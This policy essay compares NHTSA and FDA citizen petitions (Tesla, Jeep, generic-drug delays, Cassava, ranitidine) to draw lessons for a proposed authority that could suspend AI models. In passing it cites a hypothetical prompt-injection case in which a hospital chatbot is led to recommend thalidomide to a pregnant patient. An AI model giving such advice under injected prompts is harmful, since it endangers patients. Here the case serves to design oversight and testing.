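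The inspector general's two samples contain four petitions, of which NHTSA granted two. One was about poor welds in Jeep Wrangler frames. The other was about the Nissan Leaf's system for detecting who is sitting in a seat, and NHTSA later closed that investigation based on its own analysis. NHTSA denied the other two petitions, which were about rusting fuel tank shields on old Isuzu and Honda vehicles and reversing lights on the Porsche 911. With four cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of petitions granted runs from about 7% to 93%, which is too wide to be useful.

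Someone could use NHTSA's public records to calculate how often recalls follow petitions by listing every petition, linking each granted one to the investigation it started, and checking for a recall. This would not prove that the petitions caused the recalls, because NHTSA may already have been receiving complaints about the same faults. For now, vehicle petitions do not provide a reliable value for *p*, the probability that a reported danger is real enough to justify a stop.

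Petitions can account for only a small share of recalls, because petitioners file only a handful of requests a year and NHTSA oversaw 966 recalls in 2019. Petitioners also miss serious defects. Nobody petitioned about the General Motors ignition switches that investigators have linked to at least 13 deaths.

### The Jeep fuel tanks

The Center for Auto Safety's director, Clarence Ditlow, petitioned NHTSA in November 2009 about Jeep SUVs with fuel tanks behind the rear axle. By then there were reports of 12 fires, nine injuries and one death. NHTSA took more than nine months to grant the petition, and Jeep's maker, Chrysler, did not agree to a recall until June 2013. Claims Journal reported that the investigation had by then found 51 fire deaths.

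Ditlow says that at least 31 people died in fiery rear crashes after he filed. If NHTSA had answered on time, the recall would have come only about five months sooner, because most of the three and a half years between the petition and the recall went to the investigation. An earlier recall would not have saved everyone, because Chrysler's remedy was trailer hitches that protect the tank in low-speed crashes. The company maintains that the SUVs are no worse than comparable vehicles.

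Still, Ditlow identified a serious danger when only one death had been reported. A warning that early would not meet the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold for unintended harm.

### Two petitions against Tesla

Brian Sparks asked NHTSA to recall every Tesla Model S, X and 3 because he believed they could accelerate on their own. NHTSA did not count his first letter, in September 2019, as a petition because it lacked his name and address, so he filed again on 19 December. In *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, Sparks (2019) counted 109 complaints of sudden acceleration from Tesla owners. He estimated that this was about 14 complaints per 100,000 vehicle-years, compared with one for a group of other models. The gap justified an investigation, but it did not show what had caused the crashes. News coverage may also have made Tesla owners more likely to complain.

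Sparks stood to profit if Tesla's stock fell because he was shorting it, according to a CNBC report cited in Insurance Journal's *Tesla Pushes Back on Call for Probe; Denies Unintended Acceleration in Vehicles* (2020). Tesla called the petition "completely false" and said a short-seller was behind it. The law does not exclude petitioners who stand to gain, and NHTSA investigated his claims.

NHTSA reviewed 217 crashes and obtained data on 118 of them from the cars' crash recorders, Tesla's logs or video. In 97% of the sudden acceleration crashes it analysed, the driver had pushed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down, and in 90% the driver had not braked at all. About half of the crashes had happened within the driver's first six months with the car. NHTSA concluded that drivers had pressed the wrong pedal.

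Sparks thought one incident could not be the driver's fault, because the car had moved after the owner parked it and got out. NHTSA found that the owner had left the car on a snowy slope and that it had most likely slid down with its motors off. The agency denied the petition on 8 January 2021, 386 days after Sparks filed it (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2021).

The data are strong evidence of driver error in the crashes they cover. But NHTSA had no data for the other 99 crashes, and much of the data it had came from Tesla. NHTSA's engineers also noticed that some Model 3 crash reports showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up, and Tesla confirmed that its reporting software had reversed the values. The mistake did not change NHTSA's conclusion, but it shows why a regulator needs staff who can check a manufacturer's data.

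Costas Lakafossis accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal but blamed the design of the cars. A Tesla's motors slow the car when the driver eases off the accelerator, so the driver often doesn't need the brake. Lakafossis argued that this and similar differences from petrol cars make pedal mistakes more likely. He wanted Tesla to recall every car it had made since 2013 and add safeguards, such as requiring drivers to press the brake before coming to a complete stop.

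NHTSA received his petition on 21 March 2023 and denied it almost three years later, on 18 March 2026. By then the petition covered 2,259,157 cars, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026). NHTSA replied that most makers of electric cars use the same kind of braking, that it had found only a handful of relevant collisions, and that the cars had responded correctly to their drivers. It also said it knew of no evidence that his safeguards would have prevented the crashes.

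The comparison with other manufacturers is a poor argument, since a design that causes mistakes in a Tesla could cause them in other cars too. The small number of collisions is a better argument, though NHTSA had already attributed more than a hundred Tesla crashes to drivers pressing the wrong pedal in the Sparks case. Presumably the smaller count included only crashes that fitted Lakafossis's theory.

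He had supplied a technical paper and no crash reports, so it is hard to see why NHTSA needed nine times the legal time limit to answer him. It may have had more urgent work. *NHTSA Closes Defect Petition Covering 2 Million Tesla Vehicles* (Sriram, 2026) reports that in the same week NHTSA stepped up an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance software, which it had opened in October 2024. NHTSA is examining whether the software in 3.2 million vehicles fails to detect poor visibility or warn the driver about it.

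### Why NHTSA is slow, and what that means for AI

NHTSA has few people to investigate defects. In 2014 its defects office had 50 investigators for the 238 million cars and trucks on US roads, while General Motors had at least 60 safety investigators. The inspector general found that the office's staff grew from 54 to 88 between 2016 and 2021, but the number of investigations it opened each year hardly changed.

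Poor management caused some of the delays. Staff told the auditors that denials were late partly because leaders needed time to word them tactfully. In one investigation, managers agreed to give a manufacturer more time but did not tell the investigator, who drafted the paperwork six months later.

An AI authority built around CAISI, which has about 30 staff, would face the same shortage at first. It would need more people and simple procedures, such as a short standard form for denials and one official responsible for each decision.

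Petitions that lack data create more work for NHTSA, which told the Associated Press that most petitions "do not provide sufficient data" for it to evaluate them without further research. In the trailer case, NHTSA had to do extensive research of its own, but it could identify the manufacturer in only nine of 22 incidents involving box trailers. It could not establish the model year in any of them.

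Petitioners could often provide better evidence about a hosted AI model than about a car. A researcher who gets a model to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient can submit the exact prompts, and the authority's engineers can repeat the test the same day. They can't do this with a car that accelerated unexpectedly once in a car park. This advantage disappears if the provider has changed the model or the fault appears only rarely, so a petition should state which version the researcher tested and how often the prompts produced the fault. Some petitions would still be weak, and people could use AI to make them look more thorough than they are.

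Manufacturers hold much of the evidence that NHTSA needs. Damavandi and Astvansh found that when NHTSA opened an investigation, it had received an average of 44 reports of harmful incidents, while the manufacturer had received 222. In the Lakafossis case, NHTSA had to write to Tesla for information before it could assess the claim. Manufacturers often ask for more time to reply to such requests.

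AI providers have a similar advantage. The researcher can use prompts to prove that a model can give dangerous advice, but only the provider can tell from its logs how many patients' doctors have received it. An authority would therefore need the power to demand logs within hours or days. Providers would also have to be required to preserve them, so that nobody erases evidence by accident, as OpenAI's staff did with the agents' message board.

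NHTSA also faces no penalty for being late, although it has fined carmakers millions of dollars for missing their own deadlines. Joan Claybrook, a former head of the agency, told the Associated Press that Congress should allow more time for complex petitions but take money from the agency's budget or the administrator's salary if it still missed the deadline. Cutting the budget of an understaffed agency would probably make it slower. Gentler pressure has not worked well. In May 2023 NHTSA accepted the inspector general's recommendation to hold staff accountable for answering petitions within 120 days and promised new procedures by the end of July. Lakafossis, whose petition was already pending, waited more than two and a half years after that for an answer.

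For AI, the 120-day limit would be too long even if the authority met it, since the June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. A shorter deadline would need a consequence if the authority missed it. For example, an investigation could open automatically, and the provider would have to hand over its logs. Suspending the model automatically would be much riskier, because a competitor could flood the authority with petitions and wait for it to fall behind.

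## Who uses drug petitions, and for what?

Brand-name drug companies filed about two-thirds of the drug-related citizen petitions that researchers identified for 2001 to 2010, and most of the companies' petitions targeted cheaper generic copies. Doctors and consumer groups use the same procedure to ask the FDA to take a dangerous drug off the market. The drug normally stays on sale while the FDA considers the request. A petition against a generic that is awaiting approval may delay the approval, and the brand-name company earns money from each day of delay.

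### What a petition can ask for

The FDA began taking citizen petitions in the 1970s, when several agencies were trying to give ordinary people a say in their decisions. Reformers hoped this would keep industries from capturing the agencies that regulated them, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (Feldman, Frondorf and colleagues, 2017). Any "interested person" may ask the FDA to issue, change or revoke a rule or order, or to take or refrain from other administrative action. Petitioners must state the action they want and the factual and legal grounds for it. The request might concern a label's warnings, a drug's prescription-only status, or whether the FDA should approve a drug.

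A recall removes particular products from pharmacies and warehouses, and the manufacturer usually carries it out voluntarily. Withdrawing a drug's approval ends its legal sale, so the FDA normally has to offer the manufacturer a hearing first. The health secretary can suspend an approval immediately on finding an "imminent hazard" to the public. People can request any of these steps through a citizen petition.

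FDA regulations give the agency 180 days to respond to an ordinary petition, but it can meet that deadline by replying that it has not yet decided. Carrier and Wander (2012) found in *Citizen Petitions* that the agency took 2,644 days to decide a 2003 petition from Aventis about generic versions of Lovenox, which prevents blood clots. Aventis sent 12 supplements and comments in the meantime.

### Petitions against drugs already on sale

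In 1977 Public Citizen's Health Research Group asked the health secretary to suspend phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of lactic acid. The secretary, Joseph Califano, used the imminent-hazard power about three months later. This is apparently the only time anyone has used it against a drug.

Later petitions from Public Citizen took much longer. In March 2002 it asked the FDA to ban sibutramine, a weight-loss drug sold as Meridia. The FDA refused in August 2005, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug in October 2010, after a large trial found more heart attacks and strokes among patients taking it. Public Citizen petitioned against the painkiller propoxyphene in February 2006. The FDA refused in July 2009 but had the drug taken off the market in November 2010, when a new study showed it could disturb the heart's rhythm. In both cases, new evidence seems to have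 done more than the petition to change the FDA's position.

These cases are well known because the drugs turned out to be dangerous, so they are a poor guide to how often the FDA agrees. Carrier and Wander provide some evidence on petitioners outside the industry, such as universities, doctors and public interest groups. They write that the FDA denied every petition from this group, but their yearly totals include a 2001 grant to a petitioner that was neither a brand-name nor a generic company, which makes one grant in 14 decisions. Not all 14 petitions asked for a withdrawal, and a few came from law firms whose clients the researchers could not identify.

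The outcome can also depend on who runs the agency. In August 2002, groups opposed to abortion asked the FDA to revoke its approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. The agency refused more than 13 years later, in March 2016, under President Obama. In September 2025, under President Trump, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and the FDA's commissioner told Republican state attorneys general that the agency was reviewing the drug's safety.

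In May 2021 Kennedy's organisation, Children's Health Defense, petitioned the FDA to revoke its authorisation of the Covid-19 vaccines, and the FDA refused that August. Less than four years later, Kennedy took charge of the department that oversees the FDA. Aaron Siri, a lawyer who has worked with Kennedy, petitioned the FDA in 2022 to withdraw or suspend its approval of a polio vaccine given to infants.

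A sympathetic official cannot end a drug's sale just by granting such a petition, because the manufacturer can demand a hearing and then sue. Petitioners can also sue over a refusal, which is almost impossible with NHTSA, but they need standing. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the FDA's rules on mifepristone because the doctors and groups behind it had not shown an injury. Officials might be similarly sympathetic to a petition against an AI model that the president dislikes, so the authority should have to give reasons specific enough for a court to test.

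### Why delaying a generic pays

Carrier and Wander cite estimates that the first generic costs 5% to 25% less than the brand-name drug, that a second brings the price down to about half, and that the brand loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year of generics arriving. A brand-name company therefore gains from each extra day without competition, even if the FDA eventually rejects everything in its petition.

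Wellbutrin XL, an antidepressant developed by Biovail, shows how valuable a delay can be. In November 2005 the FDA tentatively approved a generic from Anchen Pharmaceuticals, but a patent dispute kept it off the market. In December Biovail petitioned the FDA to require further tests of every generic version. A court ruled on 1 August 2006 that Anchen had not infringed Biovail's patent, but Anchen still had to wait for final approval. The FDA answered the petition on 14 December, rejecting the requests that mattered, and approved Anchen's generic the same day.

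Carrier and Wander count 133 days of delay. The brand had US sales of about $1.67 billion that year, so its sales during the delay were roughly

$1.67 billion × 133/365 ≈ $609 million.

They describe this as the cost to consumers, which is too high, because patients would have paid something for the generic and some would have stayed with the brand. The following year, with a generic on the market, the brand's sales fell by more than 40%. If the same fall had begun in August, the delay preserved about

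$609 million × 0.4 ≈ $244 million

in sales. Elsewhere they give a cost to consumers of $37 million a month, or about $160 million for the whole delay.

The petition would have cost very little by comparison. If Biovail spent $1 million on it, which is only a guess, filing made financial sense as long as the chance of such a delay was better than about one in 240.

Their estimate for Ambien CR, a sleeping pill, is less convincing. They attribute $3.1 billion to the 1,225 days that the FDA took to answer a petition from the manufacturer, Sanofi. But the generic application was only 17 months old when Sanofi filed its petition, so the FDA might not have been ready to approve it for some time. Approval took another two months after the FDA answered.

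A company gains most by filing late. Let *F* be the month in which it files, *R* the number of months the FDA takes to answer, and *A* the month in which the FDA would otherwise approve the generic. If the FDA waits until it has answered, the delay is

max(0, *F* + *R* − *A*).

Suppose the FDA needs five months to answer a petition and would otherwise approve the generic 30 months after receiving the application. A petition filed in month 10 causes no delay, because the FDA answers it in month 15. If the company files the same petition in month 29, the FDA answers it in month 34, and approval is delayed by four months. Someone who sincerely believed the generic was unsafe would have good reason to file early, when the FDA could still ask for more tests without delaying approval.

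### What the studies found

Carrier and Wander searched a federal database for petitions filed between 2001 and 2010 about existing or pending drugs. They found 258 and could establish that the FDA had essentially granted or denied 161 of them.

| Who filed | Petitions found | Granted | Denied | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand-name companies | 176 | 22 | 96 | 19% |
| Generic companies | 56 | 8 | 21 | 28% |
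| Others | 26 | 1 | 13 | 7% |
| All | 258 | 31 | 130 | 19% |

Brand-name companies aimed 138 of their 176 petitions at generics. The FDA granted 18 of those and denied 74, a success rate of 20%.

These rates are uncertain because the researchers could not find the FDA's answer to 81 petitions. The overall grant rate was about 13% if the FDA granted none of the 81, and 46% if it granted them all, which is very unlikely.

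The researchers also had to interpret 51 decisions that granted one part of a petition and denied another. Some of the grants changed nothing. For example, the FDA "granted" a request that makers of generic Ditropan XL, an incontinence drug, test it both with and without food, which the agency already expected them to do. The researchers judged that 12 of the decisions were in effect grants, 23 were in effect denials and 16 were truly mixed.

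Carrier later worked with Carl Minniti on petitions that could delay a pending generic. According to Feldman and colleagues, they found that the FDA denied 92% of those filed between 2011 and 2015. The share was even higher among petitions filed shortly before a patent or other exclusive right expired. The FDA's own table shows a lower rate. Of the 105 such petitions resolved in fiscal years 2011 to 2015, the agency denied 72 outright, or 69%, granted only three in full, and split its decision on 26. Most of the gap probably comes from how Carrier and Minniti classified the split decisions.

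Feldman and colleagues studied the timing of petitions that could delay a generic drug. They matched each such petition filed between 2000 and 2012 to the generic application it was most likely to affect, using all applications approved between 2006 and 2015. More petitions arrived in the last six months before approval than in any other period they compared. Filings by competitors had roughly doubled since 2003.

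A company may learn of a problem late, so late filing does not prove bad faith. But the FDA found that half of the petitions filed between 2004 and 2006 to block generics questioned whether the body absorbs the generic in the same way as the original, long after the generic's maker had tested this. Brand-name companies could have raised many of these questions years earlier. Petitions that could delay a generic made up nearly 15% of all petitions to the FDA, which also receives requests about food, tobacco and medical devices.

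### Why filings rose after Congress acted

In September 2007 Congress passed a law to stop petitions from delaying generic drugs. The FDA may no longer delay an approval because of a petition unless it determines that the delay is necessary to protect public health, and it must consider the petition separately from the application. The law gave the FDA 180 days for a final decision on such a petition. Congress later cut this to 150 days, and the FDA cannot extend the deadline for any reason. Petitioners must certify that they are not withholding unfavourable information. The FDA can dismiss a petition whose primary purpose is delay, but only if the petition also raises no valid scientific or regulatory issue on its face.

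Filings nevertheless increased. Carrier and Wander found an average of 27 petitions a year in 2005–2007 and 34 in 2008–2010. They also report a 68% rise in petitions by brand-name companies against generics, but that figure covers only petitions whose outcome they knew. If petitions with unknown outcomes are included, the rise is one third, from 45 to 60.

They suggest that companies kept filing because petitions were cheap and a baseless one carried no penalty. Feldman and colleagues add that courts were closing off an older tactic, in which brand-name companies paid generic makers to stay out of the market, so companies looked for other ways to delay competition. Patents on many profitable drugs were also about to expire, which gave companies more generics to oppose. The law did not necessarily backfire, since filings could have risen even more without it.

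The number of generics delayed is a better test than the number of petitions. In its first three annual reports under the law, the FDA counted four delayed approvals and 72 petitions. This suggests that most petitions no longer delayed an approval, though the count may leave out cases in which staff informally waited for an answer. Companies may have kept filing because even a small chance of delay was worth the cost.

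### Fewer petitions, at a price

Filings have since fallen sharply. In October 2018 the FDA published draft guidance on how it would identify petitions meant to delay competitors, and it finalised the guidance in September 2019. The agency said it would refer such petitions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, and name them in its reports to Congress. The FDA resolved 21 petitions in the 2018 fiscal year, eight in 2019 and three in 2023.

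The FDA thinks the guidance may have contributed. The timing fits, because the draft appeared at the start of the 2019 fiscal year, but companies may also have concluded that petitions had stopped working.

In fiscal year 2022, FDA received seven petitions and judged that one was meant to delay a competitor. It had dismissed that petition in 37 days and referred it to the FTC, according to its *Fifteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*. The following year, it received four petitions and identified none as a delaying tactic. It approved 782 ordinary generics that year, and no petition delayed any of them, according to the *Sixteenth Annual Report*, the latest on FDA's list as of July 2026.

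However, the legal deadline makes the FDA put petitions about pending generics ahead of other work, including petitions that raise safety concerns about drugs people are already taking. The FDA says it has generally met the deadline partly by moving staff away from that other work. A brand-name company trying to protect its sales can therefore get a final answer in five months, while a doctor who reports a dangerous drug may wait for years. If an AI authority adopted a similar rule, the researcher who found the hospital chatbot's flaw could wait behind petitions from OpenAI's competitors.

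### The case against Shire ViroPharma

In 2017 the FTC sued Shire ViroPharma over Vancocin, an antibiotic for serious intestinal infections. It alleged that ViroPharma had sent the FDA 43 filings and sued the agency three times between 2006 and 2012 to keep generics off the market. The FDA rejected the company's arguments and approved the generics in April 2012. The FTC said the delay cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars.

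A federal court dismissed the FTC's case against ViroPharma in 2018, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal the next year. The FTC had sued under a provision that covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. ViroPharma had stopped petitioning about five years before the FTC sued, and the FTC had not shown that it was about to start again. The courts never decided whether the filings were a sham.

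Even a faster lawsuit would have been hard to win, because the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government. A company generally keeps that protection even when it hopes to hurt a competitor, unless its petition is a sham. This rule protects honest petitioners with something to gain, but it also means the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a company whose petition includes some scientific argument.

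### Bills pending in 2026

Three bills before Congress would make delaying tactics riskier or easier to reject. A Senate committee approved the Ensuring Timely Access to Generics Act in June, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a similar bill, the STOP GAMES Act, on 21 July, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Takes Action on FDA Bills Ahead of August Recess* (2026).

Representative Eric Sorensen's *Sorensen's Bipartisan Bill to Lower Prescription Drug Costs* (2026) argues that the STOP GAMES Act is necessary because the FDA currently has to investigate every claim. This is an overstatement, since the FDA can already dismiss a petition that both is meant to cause delay and raises no valid issue. The bill's text, published by GovInfo, would let the FDA dismiss a petition that met either condition. That would save work, but the FDA could then reject a sound warning because of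 the petitioner's motive.

Peter Pitts, a former FDA official, objects that the bill would weaken a useful way of raising safety concerns. He told Barker (2026), in *Sorensen drug-pricing bill draws criticism from former FDA official*, that lawsuits cause the delays to generics and that no citizen petition had ever delayed one. But the FDA's early reports list four delays caused by petitions. His warning against dismissing valid concerns along with abusive petitions is more convincing.

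The U.S. Senate's *Stop STALLING Act* (2025) would let the FTC seek penalties for sham petitions, up to the greater of $50,000 per day of FDA review or the company's revenue from the drug during the review. The FDA took 359 days to answer Biovail's petition, so the daily rate would have come to about $18 million, far less than the $244 million in sales that the delay may have preserved. Under the revenue measure, a company that received all of Wellbutrin XL's US revenue would have risked about $1.6 billion, which would be a real deterrent. However, the FTC would have to prove that a single petition was objectively baseless, or that a series of petitions was an attempt to use the process itself against a competitor.

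As of June 2026, the Stop STALLING Act had been waiting for a full Senate vote since April 2025 (Congress Docket, *Stop STALLING Act*). By November, industry opposition and delays had stalled drug-pricing reform more broadly (LaPointe, 2026, *Republicans contend with lack of drug policy action, despite controlling Congress*). All three bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before January.

### When an AI company would gain from a petition

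A petition to suspend an AI model already in use would resemble Public Citizen's petitions more than Biovail's. The model would keep running during the review, so a competitor with a baseless complaint would gain little beyond bad publicity for its rival. An investor betting against the company could still profit if the publicity lowered its share price, which is a reason to make petitioners disclose such bets. But if filing a petition automatically suspended the model, a competitor would benefit immediately, even if its evidence was weak.

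The risk would also be greater if the government had to approve models before release, as Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act proposes. A competitor could wait until approval was close and then report a danger it had known about for months. If a company earns $10 million a day from its model and expects a rival's new model to take a fifth of those sales, delaying the rival by 30 days would be worth $60 million in revenue.

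Congress could reduce this risk by copying the best part of the 2007 law and letting a petition delay a release only if the authority finds the danger justifies the delay. Petitioners should also have to state when they discovered the problem and who paid for the work. The authority should still consider evidence from competitors, since Amazon was right about the Fable 5 bypass.

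## Does a denied petition mean a false alarm?

A denied petition isn't necessarily a false alarm. An authority may deny a petition because the product is safe, but also because no rule covers the danger, nobody else has complained, or the petitioner used the wrong procedure. The FDA denied 81% of the drug petitions whose outcome Carrier and Wander could establish, but some of those petitioners may have been right about the facts.

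### What a denial rate leaves out

Every petition falls into one of four groups, depending on what the authority decided and whether the product was dangerous enough to justify the request. The letters stand for the number of petitions in each group.

| | Dangerous | Not dangerous enough |
|---|---|---|
| Granted | *A* | *B* |
| Denied | *C* | *D* |

Official decisions give only the row totals, *A* + *B* petitions granted and *C* + *D* denied. If *N* is the number of petitions, the denial rate is (*C* + *D*)/*N*, while the share of petitions that were false alarms is (*B* + *D*)/*N*. These are equal only if *B* = *C*, when the authority wrongly grants as many petitions as it wrongly denies.

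An agency's record of denials doesn't show how many petitions were false alarms. Suppose an agency denies 80 of 100 petitions. If it decided every case correctly, 80 of the petitions were false alarms. If every grant was correct but half of the denied petitions described real dangers, only 40 were.

A grant doesn't prove danger either. When NHTSA grants a defect petition, it only agrees to investigate.

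False alarms do little harm when the authority denies them (*D*) and far more when it grants them (*B*). When the authority wrongly denies a petition (*C*), a system that should have been suspended keeps running even though someone asked for its suspension.

### Tesla's door releases

Fortune (2025) reported that Kevin Clouse, a Tesla owner in Georgia, says he was trapped in his car in 2023. In November 2025 he asked NHTSA to investigate the 2022 Model 3. Its doors open electrically, and if the power fails, people in the front have to find an unlabelled lever near the window switches. The back doors have no mechanical release.

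NHTSA denied the petition in July 2026. Clouse had argued that the design broke the federal standard for door locks, but that standard is meant to keep people from being thrown out in a crash and does not cover where a release should be or how to label it. The agency also found only one matching complaint among 179,031 cars, and it was about Clouse's own car. NHTSA's *Denial of a petition to open a defect investigation* concludes that further investigation was unlikely to find a safety defect.

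Yet NHTSA also wrote that a release people can't easily find could lead to severe injury or death after a crash or fire. It had granted a separate petition to start writing a rule on door exits for all vehicles. Electrek's *NHTSA denies Tesla door-release defect petition, opens new door rules* reports that the agency had been investigating door handles on the Tesla Model Y since September 2025, after parents reported children trapped in the back seat. A bill in Congress cites 15 deaths tied to door handles. The Model 3 investigation that Electrek lists as open was NHTSA's review of Clouse's petition, which ended with the denial.

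The lack of a rule rebuts only part of Clouse's case, because US law lets NHTSA order a recall for a safety defect even if the car meets every standard. The number of complaints is also weak evidence about this hazard. The problem appears only when a car loses power and someone has to get out quickly, and a person who dies that way can't file a complaint. NHTSA points out that the owner's manual shows where the lever is, but few passengers will consult it during a fire.

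A rule for every manufacturer is a sensible response to a design problem that may extend beyond Tesla. However, Reuters notes that NHTSA often takes years to issue new rules, and Electrek expects this one to cover only future vehicles. The hazard seems real, but nobody knows how often it will hurt someone in a 2022 Model 3, so calling the petition a false alarm would be a guess.

An AI authority could decide the case of the hospital's chatbot the same way. It could tell the researcher that no rule requires a model to resist prompt injection and that no patient has complained, without testing whether the model recommends thalidomide.

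### Cassava Sciences

In August 2021 Jordan Thomas, a lawyer at Labaton Sucharow, petitioned the FDA to halt two clinical trials of simufilam, an Alzheimer's drug that Cassava Sciences was developing. The firm's *FDA Citizen Petition* (2021) asked the agency to audit the company's research before letting the trials continue. Reuters' *Cassava Sciences faces U.S. criminal probe tied to Alzheimer's drug* reports that his clients, the neuroscientist David Bredt and the cardiologist Geoffrey Pitt, had bet against Cassava's shares. The price had passed $135 in July and plunged after news of the petition. Bredt and Pitt disclosed their bets in November.

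The FDA denied the petition in February 2022 without deciding whether the research was sound. According to Gaffney (2022) in *Want an investigation into data irregularities?*, the agency's objections were procedural. It held that a citizen petition can't request an investigation or enforcement action, and that answering this one might have revealed confidential information about an unapproved drug. The FDA wrote that it was denying the petition "solely" because the requests did not belong in one, but it did not suggest where to send them instead.

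Cassava's chief executive, Remi Barbier, welcomed the decision and repeated that the allegations were false. Fierce Biotech's *Cassava scores a win as FDA declines to intervene in petition* quotes him suggesting that the petition process was "not to be trifled with by stock market participants". The FDA's letter did not support either claim.

Later investigations supported much of the petition. The SEC (2024), the US securities regulator, found that Hoau-Yan Wang, a university scientist and Cassava consultant, had received information that let him identify about a third of the patients in an earlier trial. The SEC said he manipulated the data to make the drug appear to dramatically improve biological markers of Alzheimer's. The petition had questioned the retesting of such markers. The SEC also alleged that a Cassava executive had hand-picked patient data to support a claim about memory,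 though the full data showed no measurable improvement. Cassava agreed to pay a $40 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations.

The petition's claim that someone had altered images in Wang's published research remains unproven. A committee at his university found evidence "highly suggestive of deliberate scientific misconduct" but could not settle the question because Wang could not provide his original data or notebooks, according to Science Integrity Digest's *Investigation finds ‘egregious misconduct’ by CUNY scientist* (2023).

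Prosecutors charged Wang with fraud in June 2024, then dropped the case in October 2025 after the jury had been chosen. Compliance Week's *DOJ dismisses indictment against Cassava advisor amid legal flaws* reports that the Justice Department called this "in the interests of justice" and gave up the right to bring the charges again. Wang's law firm, Dykema (2025), calls the dismissal a complete vindication and blames "profit-seeking short sellers" for the allegations. According to Stempel, Pandey and Roy, Cassava said in February 2026 that the department had also ended its investigation of the company. No court has found that Wang faked data, but the dismissal did not show that his data were reliable.

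It is less clear that the FDA should have stopped the trials. Simufilam did not help patients, but NeurologyLive (2025) describes its safety profile as favourable. A halt could have spared participants the effort of testing a drug with doubtful evidence behind it, though perhaps not much physical harm. The SEC's findings are much better evidence for the petitioners' case than the drug's failure, which doesn't prove them right because most experimental Alzheimer's drugs fail.

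### Valisure and ranitidine

Valisure's 2019 petition against the heartburn drug ranitidine relied on a misleading test, but the FDA eventually had the drug withdrawn. Lab Manager's *Ranitidine Zantac Recall Brings into Question Accuracy of Safety Testing Methods* reports that Valisure found more than 3,000,000 nanograms of NDMA per tablet. The permissible daily intake is 96 nanograms, so one tablet would have contained about 85 years of permissible intake.

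Most of that NDMA probably came from the test. Emery Pharma (2020), another laboratory, explains that Valisure heated the drug to at least 130°C, which the FDA considered unsuitable because the heat itself generates NDMA. The FDA's own test used lower temperatures and found much less. *FDA finds ‘unacceptable level’ of carcinogen in ranitidine*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the agency still called the level unacceptable. Later in 2019, RAPS, an association of regulatory specialists, reported that the FDA had found NDMA in every sample. The agency compared the levels with those in grilled or smoked meat, though some exceeded its limit.

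In January 2020 Emery Pharma filed its own petition, arguing that ranitidine also forms NDMA at the temperatures it can reach in transport and storage. The FDA had the drug removed that April for much the same reason. *FDA seeks withdrawal of heartburn drugs due to new carcinogen concerns* (Brennan, 2020) reports that NDMA increased significantly in samples stored at higher temperatures. Another concern was that ranitidine turns into NDMA in the body, but FDA-led research described in *FDA studies* (Oakes, 2021) found no sign of this.

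Valisure was right that ranitidine was unstable but greatly overstated how much NDMA people were swallowing. The FDA tested the drug. If it had checked only Valisure's method, it would have had good grounds to reject the petition, and a drug it later wanted withdrawn might have stayed on sale. An AI authority should likewise test the model. If a researcher's prompts don't work on the first attempt, the authority's engineers should try variations before concluding that the model is safe.

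### The danger nobody petitioned about

The General Motors ignition switch is in none of the four groups because nobody filed a petition about it. The switch could slip out of position while someone was driving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. According to Claims Journal, GM withheld details for more than ten years before recalling the cars in 2014. A compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

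NHTSA already had thousands of complaints about the cars, and critics say that was enough evidence to act sooner. But each driver knew about only one stalled car, and a petition requires somebody to recognise a pattern. A clinician using a chatbot would have the same difficulty, and might ignore a strange answer about a drug without knowing that a hundred others had received it too.

An authority that looked for misses only among the petitions it had denied would therefore find no mistake in the GM case.

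### Why a bad motive doesn't settle the matter

Brian Sparks and the Cassava petitioners, Bredt and Pitt, had the same motive, since they had all bet against the companies they accused. NHTSA's crash data contradicted Sparks, while the SEC's findings supported Bredt and Pitt on important points. Clouse had no known financial stake, but his petition was denied.

Valisure's interests were mixed. HBW Insight's *Online Pharmacy Stirs Ranitidine Controversy With Petition To Halt Sales* (2019) notes that Valisure's petition also asked for regulations requiring independent chemical testing of drugs, which is the company's line of work. But it also ran a pharmacy, which stopped selling ranitidine and did not expect a refund for its stock. RAPS reported that when the FDA later criticised Valisure's laboratory practices, the company replied that its tests were "only for informational and marketing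 purpose". That is a reason to repeat its tests, but the FDA's own tests also found NDMA.

A petitioner's motive affects how much an authority can infer from the petition alone. Suppose that 2% of suspected flaws in AI models are serious enough to justify suspending the model. If a neutral researcher reports half of the serious flaws but only 5% of the others, a report raises the probability that the flaw is serious from 2% to about 17%. If a short-seller reports half of each kind, a report leaves the probability at 2%.

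The authority then runs a test that detects 90% of serious flaws and wrongly flags 5% of systems without one. A positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 18, whoever filed the petition. The probability of danger rises to about 79% for the researcher's report and 27% for the short-seller's. If a second, independent test of the same quality is also positive, the probability for the short-seller's report rises to about 87%. An authority can therefore take a self-interested petition seriously as long as it does more testing of its own.

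Disclosure also helps the authority see that a petitioner may have left out inconvenient results, and helps investors judge why someone is publicising a danger. It has to come with the petition to be useful for this, but Bredt and Pitt revealed their bets three months after the shares had begun to fall.

### Records an AI authority would need

To measure its errors, an AI authority would have to record why it denied each request. If it denied a request because it ran the prompts 500 times and the model refused every time, that is evidence that the model is safe, at least against those prompts. The authority should separately count denials for reasons such as "no rule applies", "wrong form" or "not enough staff", because they aren't evidence of safety.

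The provider should have to preserve its logs, the exact version of the model and the model's settings as soon as a petition arrives. Otherwise the authority could be left like the university committee that investigated Wang, with serious suspicions and no original data to check. A provider can replace a hosted model overnight, so waiting until the authority has decided to investigate would often be too late.

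Staff who had no part in a denial should re-examine it at fixed times, perhaps six months and three years later. They would repeat the original test, try newer attacks, and look for incidents since the denial. Without fixed dates, the authority would tend to revisit only the denials that became scandals. The second check is necessary because evidence can take years to appear; the SEC announced its findings on Cassava more than two and a half years after the FDA's denial.

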